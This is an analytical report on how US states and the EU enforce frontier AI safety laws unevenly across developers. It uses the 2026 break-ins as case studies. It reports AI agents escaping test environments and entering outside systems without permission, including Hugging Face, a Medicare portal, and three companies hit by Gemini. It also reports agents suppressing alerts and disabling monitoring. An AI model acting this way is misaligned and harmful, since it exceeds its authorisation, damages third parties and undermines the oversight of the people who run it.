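# Uneven enforcement against AI developers and its effect on industry safety norms

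## The rules, the voluntary practices and who enforces them

Enforcement is uneven when enforcers treat firms differently for similar conduct under the same rule. An enforcer here is any public body that can investigate or penalise a firm, such as a regulator, a US state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), or the European Union's AI Office. Uneven enforcement matters in AI because a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and each watches what happens to the others. If a regulator penalises one and leaves another alone, the rest may draw conclusions about which safety measures are worth taking.

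In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the complaint had come to light by early December.

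An investigation may still be under way, but OpenAI's rivals cannot tell. They can see only an accusation followed by nearly ten months of official silence. The case may therefore be an example of *visible non-enforcement*, meaning an apparent breach that the industry knows about and that draws no action within a reasonable time. However, OpenAI disputes the breach, and nobody has settled how long is reasonable under a law in its first year.

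California has, however, acted against OpenAI in another matter. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and the state opened a formal investigation. At the end of September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena, which he announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The same office therefore looks passive towards OpenAI in one matter and active in another. This contrast is not enough to support a charge of uneven enforcement, which needs a comparison between firms that did much the same thing.

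### What counts as uneven

Suppose five developers skip the same test and an enforcer penalises only one. If the enforcer normally sues over skipped tests, it spared the other four, perhaps because they are prominent or expensive to fight in court. If it normally takes no action, it singled out the firm it penalised, and that firm has reason to think somebody in government dislikes it. Both are possible because of *enforcement discretion*, an enforcer's legal freedom to choose which breaches to pursue. Outsiders often don't know enough about the enforcer's past decisions to tell which has happened.

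There is hardly any history of enforcement against AI developers. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that, on the day his department announced the OpenAI subpoena, Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A close look is milder treatment than a subpoena, but knowing whether the difference is unfair would require comparing the two companies' conduct.

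Enforcement can also be uneven between jurisdictions, when two enforcers respond differently to the same conduct. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama, which had signed a multistate letter, went further and announced a subpoena on August 24, about five weeks before California's (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). This stretches the definition of uneven enforcement, since each office works under its own state's statutes, but it fits where those statutes impose nearly the same duty, as the AI laws of California and New York do. A developer then runs a different risk for the same act depending on which state has jurisdiction.

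Taking no action under a rule that does not apply is not uneven enforcement. California officials said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the statute's wording. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in property damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but only where this materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. Closing these gaps is up to legislators. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a broader bill, called the narrower law a mistake, and Bonta has since joined a state senator in proposing AI "speed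 limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

A general withdrawal of enforcement is different because it treats every firm alike. If officials stop enforcing a rule altogether, the rule may become worthless, but no developer gains an advantage over another through official favour. The nearest current example is the federal government's position. President Trump opposes federal AI safety legislation and relies instead on a pledge that six companies signed together at the end of September 2026. This is restraint more than withdrawal, since Congress had passed no frontier safety law to enforce. The restraint may also be incomplete. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was stepping up a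 probe of OpenAI and other developers in the same week.

### What the companies promised

Frontier developers were making safety promises well before any statute required them to keep one. A *voluntary safety practice* is a measure that no law requires, or that goes beyond what the law requires. The first prominent set came on July 21, 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, with biology and cybersecurity as priorities. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, including by their own staff. Other commitments were to tell one another how users get around safeguards, tell the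 public more about what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out that nothing in the promises tied the tests to the decision to release a model, so a company could run the tests, get a bad result and release the model anyway without breaking its word. They also doubted that the promises would have much force without legislation.

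The next round addressed part of that. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 the major US developers promised to maintain and follow *safety frameworks*. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do if it finds them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the common design: the company sets tiers of risk in advance, and a model that crosses into a higher tier triggers specific protective measures. OpenAI calls its plan the Preparedness Framework, Google has a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had the hardest edge, since it committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the group behind the complaint against OpenAI, so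 the account is a critic's.)

The most recent addition is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into outside systems, accept independent audits, and have a board-level committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcing the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Within days, an OpenAI executive conceded that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

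### What the law adds

Four laws now supplement these promises. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The fourth is the EU's AI Act, which includes rules on general-purpose models.

California was the first of the three states to act. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Legislators deliberately built the law on existing industry practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own precautions while giving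 public bodies the power to check them.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, protective measures, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its own models, but the statute does not prescribe how. Once the company has published its framework, failing to follow it is itself a violation, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The duty to comply has no such exception. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework and releases a model in breach of it therefore has a defence for what it said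 about the release but, on the face of the text, none for the release itself.

A company may also change its framework at any time, as long as it justifies any material change and publishes it within 30 days, and no provision forbids a weaker version. The statute does not require a company to submit its most demanding plan either. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy SB 53, so the law does not cover its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Gallagher also reports the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers the lack of prescription a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. A flexible law may be the only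 workable kind for now, but it still binds a company only to the commitments it chose to write down.

This makes uneven enforcement harder to measure. Suppose one developer's framework promises outside testing before every release, a rival's promises it "where appropriate", and both skip it. The first has broken SB 53, but the second may not have. The attorney general would be applying the law faithfully by suing only the first, but other developers could reasonably see the suit as a penalty for promising more.

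New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally tougher than California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. California's legislators had made the same tenfold cut to their own bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year, according to Government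 Technology.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of a company's voluntary commitments. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, including for refusing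 to answer its requests for information.

| Law | Enforcer | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
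| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission, through the AI Office | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers August 2, 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is $300 million. California would have to penalize 300 separate violations at the maximum rate to match that, and SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. As of December 2026, only California and the EU have frontier AI laws in force that allow penalties, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months.

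Rivals will also see little of how SB 53 works in practice. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't show a developer whether a competitor reported an incident or got into trouble for failing to. Lawsuits are public, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, including when a company breaks its own safety framework. The Midas Project could publish its accusation but not seek a penalty, and the private plaintiffs who have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in did so under California's computer fraud law.

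## Why enforcers treat similar AI developers differently

Before an enforcer can penalise an AI developer, someone must notice the conduct, lawyers must find a rule that covers it, investigators must gather enough evidence to prove a breach, and the head of the office must decide the case is worth the staff time. A case can stop at any of these points, usually without an announcement.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, although nothing in SB 53, California's AI safety law, required it to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office went ahead anyway under older, more general laws. It had opened an investigation by early September, and it sued on November 16. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex seemed more promising because SB 53 expressly requires large developers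 to follow their own safety frameworks, but it has so far led to no known public action.

Small differences at each of the four points can produce a large difference in outcome. Suppose that two developers commit the same breach. One publishes a lot and has many users, so its case has an 80% chance of getting past each point. The other publishes less and has fewer users, so its case has a 60% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the first developer faces a penalty with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the second with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates how one firm could face about three times the risk of another without anyone in government favouring either.

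### Rules that leave room for argument

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" grade for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models at that grade, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

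OpenAI answered that it had not needed the safeguards. Nolan reported that the company reads its framework as requiring them only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

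OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagree about the facts. OpenAI said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

On logic alone, OpenAI's position is harder to defend than its critics'. OpenAI has to be right that the framework requires the safeguards only when a model has autonomy as well as high cyber risk, and that this model lacked autonomy. Its critics are right if either claim is false.

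The odds could be quite different in court. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and a safety framework under SB 53 resembles both a contract and a rule, because it is a private document that a statute has made binding. The attorney general would have to argue for the contract reading in the first case under a new law, with no agreed test for the disputed ability. A cautious lawyer might prefer to wait for a developer that had broken a clearer promise.

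An enforcer could reasonably decline a case because the developer's safety framework is ambiguous, but this would produce uneven results. Each developer writes its own framework, so some are more ambiguous than others, and enforcers will tend to pick cases where the company wrote clearly. Because California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office does not discuss possible investigations, rivals can't tell whether the office found OpenAI's reading of its framework convincing, thought the case too risky, or is still working on it.

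### How many cases an office can carry

Investigating a frontier developer takes people who understand both litigation and machine learning, and few public bodies have many of them. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. Cheng reported that Bonta told a conference in September that AI was a top priority and a matter of "all hands on deck". Even so, his office probably could not staff four cases of that size at once, and if one case takes all the available lawyers, cases against other developers have to wait.

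An office that is short of staff also has a reason to keep pursuing a company it already knows. Once its lawyers have spent months learning how OpenAI runs its tests, who approves them and which records it keeps, another case against OpenAI takes less work than a first case against Google. A company can therefore face more enforcement simply because it has faced enforcement before.

Something similar happens among states. Fifteen of them signed the same demand to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Signing a joint letter takes an office far less work than starting its own inquiry into Meta.

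States have also sued OpenAI over its effect on ordinary users. Florida was the first, filing a ten-count complaint against Altman and five OpenAI entities on June 1, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General attributes the harm to a drive to win the AI race. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law, and the Attorney General wants Altman to pay personally. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia or coached people to harm themselves or others, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

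These suits concern a consumer product rather than the control of experimental models, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI tests less safely than its rivals. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, and a company with more users will receive more complaints even if its product is no worse. The suits still affect how the industry sees enforcement, because a rival that only counts lawsuits will conclude that the states are singling out OpenAI.

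The European Commission's AI Office also has a capacity problem. It supervises general-purpose models for the whole European Union, and its staff have to rely on the provider's results unless they can test a model's dangerous abilities themselves. The office has not had enforcement powers long enough for its choices to show a pattern.

### What developers reveal about themselves

Enforcers get most of their information about accidents inside AI companies from the companies themselves, which may be slow to find out. The state says that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out of their test environment. If Hugging Face had been less alert, there might have been no case.

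OpenAI's own publications supplied part of the evidence against it. Bonta's suit cites the company's report in October that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research paper in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone. The suit also quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. A developer that had looked less hard for such problems, or had not disclosed its findings, would have given the state's lawyers less evidence.

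Using a developer's publications as evidence in a lawsuit may persuade other developers to publish less, but enforcers who ignore those publications give up the best evidence they have. In response to the suit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri stressed the company's openness, citing its detailed technical reports, the independent reports and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

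California Attorney General Bonta gives a different account of OpenAI's openness. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) also reported an accusation of stonewalling. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal about the incidents it chooses to describe and still withhold the complete list that an investigator wants.

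The figure of 80 is a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with other developers. There is no common definition of losing control of an agent, and a developer with better monitoring will find more cases. Unless Anthropic, Google and Meta count the same events in the same way, nobody can say whether 80 is unusually high.

A broader reporting duty would help, and OpenAI has asked for one. In August, according to Constantin, it became the first major AI company to request changes to SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, which the current law does not. OpenAI has already faced the consequences of disclosure and would benefit if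 its competitors had to disclose too, but that is no reason to reject the proposal.

### What an earlier agreement adds

California's attorney general has oversight of OpenAI that he lacks over the other frontier developers, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and his office oversees how charities use their assets. When the company wanted to restructure, Attorney General Bonta's office investigated and negotiated for about a year and a half before it let the plan go ahead. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to protect the charitable assets, give priority to safety and keep the company in California.

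OpenAI needed California's approval to convert from nonprofit control, which gave the state an opportunity to extract promises from it. The resulting memorandum is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. Anthropic, Google and Meta never needed such approval, so the state had no comparable opportunity with them. An identical accident at one of those companies would raise fewer legal questions in California because of how its founders set it up.

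An agreement of this kind can make an enforcer either stricter or more lenient. Bonta had approved the restructuring, so he had some reason to hope that it was working and to avoid a public dispute about whether he had asked for too little. Relations were cordial at the time. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about the safety of children who use ChatGPT.

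But the agreement also made him answerable for OpenAI's later behaviour in a way he was not for Anthropic's. Campaigners used this against him. The Economic Security Project publicly called on Bonta to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the nonprofit's board was really independent. After OpenAI's models carried out a break-in, doing nothing would have looked worse for him than for an official who had never vouched for the company.

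The memorandum may help explain why Bonta was watching OpenAI so closely, but he did not need it to sue, because the laws named on the front of his complaint apply to any business in California. However, he sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure.

### Politics and government contracts

A government that buys AI can hurt a developer without accusing it of breaking any rule. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the Pentagon,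 which it said limited much the same uses.

Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the company was likely to show that the government had illegally retaliated against it for speaking out. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

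Armed forces are entitled to choose their suppliers, and a commander may reasonably not want a contractor to decide which lawful operations its software can support. Declining to renew a contract would have been enough to address that concern. The supply-chain label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

Anthropic lost federal business over restrictions it had adopted voluntarily, and a competitor announced a deal within hours. This was not uneven enforcement in the strict sense, since no agency was applying a safety rule to Anthropic and sparing OpenAI, but other developers are unlikely to ignore it. The dispute did not permanently end Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, and in September the company signed the White House pledge on frontier AI.

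The treatment of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way at first. At the start of 2026 users of the social network X, which xAI owned, were getting its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Governments reacted within weeks:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act.
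- Bonta opened an investigation into xAI and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.
- The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

In the same week that Ofcom began its investigation, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

Political favoritism is a plausible explanation for the Pentagon's different treatment of Grok and Anthropic, given Musk's closeness to the administration at various times, but the two cases are not a fair comparison. The Pentagon was choosing software in both, and it objected to a limit on military use in Anthropic's case. Grok's images of private individuals were disgraceful, but they had no direct bearing on military use.

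The other governments responded differently because they had different laws available. British and European legislators had written theirs mainly for online platforms, and Grok was part of one. Ofcom explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images people made with the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The British regulator could therefore act on an image made with Grok on the platform, but not on the same image made with the same model in the standalone service.

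Bonta's quick response to Grok also suggests that his office does not care only about OpenAI. Officials from both parties have pursued OpenAI. Bonta is a Democrat and the attorneys general of Florida and Alabama are Republicans, so party loyalty cannot explain all three cases. Ambition might, since state attorneys general usually have to win elections and suing a famous technology company earns more attention than suing an obscure one. But a famous company's conduct also tends to affect more people, so an official would often choose the same target whether acting from ambition or duty.

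### The 2026 break-ins compared

The fairest test of uneven treatment so far comes from the summer of 2026, when models from four developers turned out to have entered other organisations' systems. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases from cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

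Meta confirmed that one of its AI models hacked another company during testing ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", CNN, August 2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", The Indian Express, September 2026). In another serious OpenAI incident besides the one involving Hugging Face, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026).

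| Developer and target | Severity | Disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Hundreds of agents over about two and a half days; no serious damage | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI days later; OpenAI went public on July 21 | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit in California; subpoena in Alabama; joint demand from 15 states |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, June | Breach of a government health data portal; direct effects minor, according to the prime minister | Australian government learned of it in September | Prime minister called it "completely unacceptable" |
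| Anthropic: outside systems in four incidents | Real systems entered; one model placed a malicious package in a public software repository | Between July 30 and September 9 | Not a defendant in California's suit; Bonta "looking very closely" at the company |
| Google: three companies | Real companies' systems entered during tests | Public by September | Not a defendant in California's suit; subject to the state's general monitoring |
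| Meta: one company | A real company's systems entered during a test | Public by August | Not a defendant in California's suit; subject to the state's general monitoring |

The incidents are similar in outline. In each, a developer was testing or running a capable model, the model entered systems without permission, and people outside the company found out afterwards. California has sued one of the four companies. When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena to OpenAI, it said only that it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

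An impartial official could take some differences between the incidents seriously. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together and went on for days without OpenAI noticing. The Medicare breach involved a government's health data, and that government did not learn of it for about three months. California also accuses OpenAI of missing earlier warnings. The public accounts of Google's and Meta's incidents describe nothing on that scale.

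Anthropic is the harder case to distinguish from OpenAI. It had four incidents, and the malicious package could have harmed people outside the test. Anthropic blamed a faulty connection to the internet, which amounts to admitting that it ran dangerous tests in a badly secured environment. California accuses OpenAI of much the same thing. In Anthropic's favour, its models had been told, and may have believed, that they were attacking simulated targets. That affects how worrying their behaviour was, but it matters much less to a company whose real systems they entered.

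The timing of the disclosures is hard to interpret. Anthropic and Meta came forward only days after OpenAI, according to Constantin. That may show admirable speed, or OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their own records or reveal something they already knew. OpenAI went first and so drew most of the public anger. By the time Google's incidents became public in September, news of a model breaking out of a test was less startling.

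### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court about seven weeks after serving his September subpoena. The complaint's caption cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public officials to stop a public nuisance, roughly an activity that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the general public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) named the same two grounds.

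Bonta's lawyers did not present the case against OpenAI as the first test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. The statute does not appear in the caption or in the complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, even though it makes following a published safety framework a legal duty and one of Bonta's main accusations is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. His lawyers may still be able to raise SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

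The remedies probably explain part of this. SB 53 provides for financial penalties, but even several million dollars would be trivial for OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and to give up the profits from the practices he objects to. He can seek such orders under nuisance and unfair competition law. He would also avoid arguing over what an ambiguous framework required, although he would have to persuade a judge that careless software testing can be a public nuisance.

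OpenAI's spokesperson, Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point about the nuisance claim. In that claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or oversight, leaving the public to bear the cost of protecting itself. Much of that could also describe the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

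The claim of deception is more specific to OpenAI. Bonta says the company repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were not good enough. To bring the same claim against another developer, he would have to find similar assurances and show that they were misleading. A company that had promised less about its testing would be harder to sue for deception, even if its testing were no safer.

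Differences in cooperation could also explain why an enforcer treats the companies differently. Enforcers generally go easier on firms that answer questions fully, partly to encourage others to do the same and partly because full answers let enforcers fix the problem without a lawsuit. If Anthropic gave Bonta's office a complete account and OpenAI sent only blog posts, suing only OpenAI would be defensible. However, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. Outsiders cannot check how forthcoming its competitors have been, or whether Bonta questioned them as closely.

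Bonta may also have had political reasons to act against OpenAI. He had been criticized for approving its restructuring, so he had reason to show that he could be tough on the company. OpenAI was also the developer that voters knew. Neither fact shows that he treated the company unfairly, because a case can be fully justified even if the official bringing it has a political motive. His friendly words about Altman a year earlier also make a long-standing grudge unlikely.

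Ordinary reasons are enough to explain why California sued OpenAI first. OpenAI's known incidents were larger, it was slow to notice them, and, according to the state, it obstructed the investigation. These reasons would be less convincing if California never acted against anyone else. Bonta's office had been looking at Anthropic for only weeks when it sued OpenAI, and a small team may sensibly finish one case before opening another. If the court accepts that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, the office could use that precedent against the other three companies.

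## What rivals learn when a firm is punished or spared

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when breaking it would cost more on average. The economist Gary Becker developed this idea in a 1968 article on crime and punishment, and it comes down to one inequality. Let p be the probability of a penalty as the company sees it, F the size of the penalty and c the cost of complying. The company complies when

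p × F > c

Most companies have a fair idea of what compliance costs, and the statute usually sets a maximum penalty. The probability of being punished is much harder to judge, especially under a new law with hardly any cases, so companies have to estimate it partly from what happens to others. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) describes this process for American paper mills. Mill operators may conclude that their own violations are riskier than they thought after seeing a regulator fine another mill, or less risky after seeing several violations go unpunished.

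*Specific deterrence* is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the penalized firm, and *general deterrence* is its effect on the conduct of other firms. *Contagion* occurs when other firms learn of a breach and then commit it too.

### How one case changes the perceived risk

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to run a safety test that the law requires. The test costs $300,000 and the penalty for skipping it is $1 million. (SB 53 has the same maximum for one violation, but the other numbers here are invented.) The developer doesn't know whether the enforcer is committed to enforcing the law, and puts the chance at 50%. It believes that a committed enforcer acts on 80% of breaches and an uncommitted one on 10%. The perceived probability of a penalty is then

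0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

On average, skipping the test would cost the developer $450,000 in penalties, so it runs the test.

Now a competitor skips the same test. The whole industry hears about it and the enforcer does nothing. A committed enforcer lets a breach go 20% of the time and an uncommitted one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the enforcer is committed:

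(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

The perceived probability of a penalty falls to about 23% and the expected penalty to $227,000. Skipping the test is now cheaper than running it, although neither the law nor the price of the test has changed. If the enforcer had penalised the competitor instead, the perceived probability would have risen to about 72%.

| What the developer has seen | Chance that the enforcer is committed | Perceived probability of a penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
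|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 45% | $450,000 | Comply |
| One spared breach | 18% | 23% | $227,000 | Break the rule |
| Two spared breaches | 5% | 13% | $133,000 | Break the rule |
| One penalty | 89% | 72% | $722,000 | Comply |
| One spared breach, then one penalty | 64% | 55% | $548,000 | Comply |

With these numbers, an enforcer can recover from a missed case by penalising the next offender. A penalty is strong evidence of commitment because an uncommitted enforcer hardly ever penalises anyone, while a spared breach is weaker evidence against commitment because even a committed enforcer sometimes lets one go. But if rivals expected a committed enforcer to act on 95% of breaches and an uncommitted one on 30%, they would learn much more from a single spared breach than from a single penalty.

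The starting belief also matters. A developer that was 80% sure of the enforcer's commitment would still put the risk at 43% after one spared breach, and would keep running the test. An agency with a long record can therefore drop a case without the serious damage that a new agency might suffer.

If the test costs a frontier developer more than $1 million, complying is more expensive than paying a $1 million penalty, even if the penalty is certain. The law can then encourage compliance only through the other consequences of getting caught, such as court orders, lost customers or bad relations with officials.

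### When silence tells rivals little

The example assumes everybody knows that the competitor broke the rule, but rivals are usually less sure. Suppose they think the competitor is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and that neither kind of enforcer would penalise an innocent firm. They would then expect a committed enforcer to take no action 60% of the time and an uncommitted one 95% of the time. After seeing no action, they lower their estimate of the chance that the enforcer is committed only to 39%, and their estimate of the chance of a penalty to 37%. The expected penalty is then $371,000, so they keep running the test. Even a 21% chance that the competitor was innocent would be enough to keep them compliant.

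OpenAI's rivals are in roughly this position after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A rival whose lawyers find OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework plausible may conclude that ambiguous wording in such a framework is a good defence, but it has little reason to think that California's attorney general is weak.

The length of the silence also matters, since rivals can learn nothing from a week without a penalty. At the mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, the average fine came more than five months after the violation, even though the mills reported their pollution every month and the limits were numerical. A first case under SB 53 could reasonably take much longer. Ten months without public action over GPT-5.3-Codex should lower rivals' estimates of the risk of a penalty somewhat, but less than an announcement that the case was closed would.

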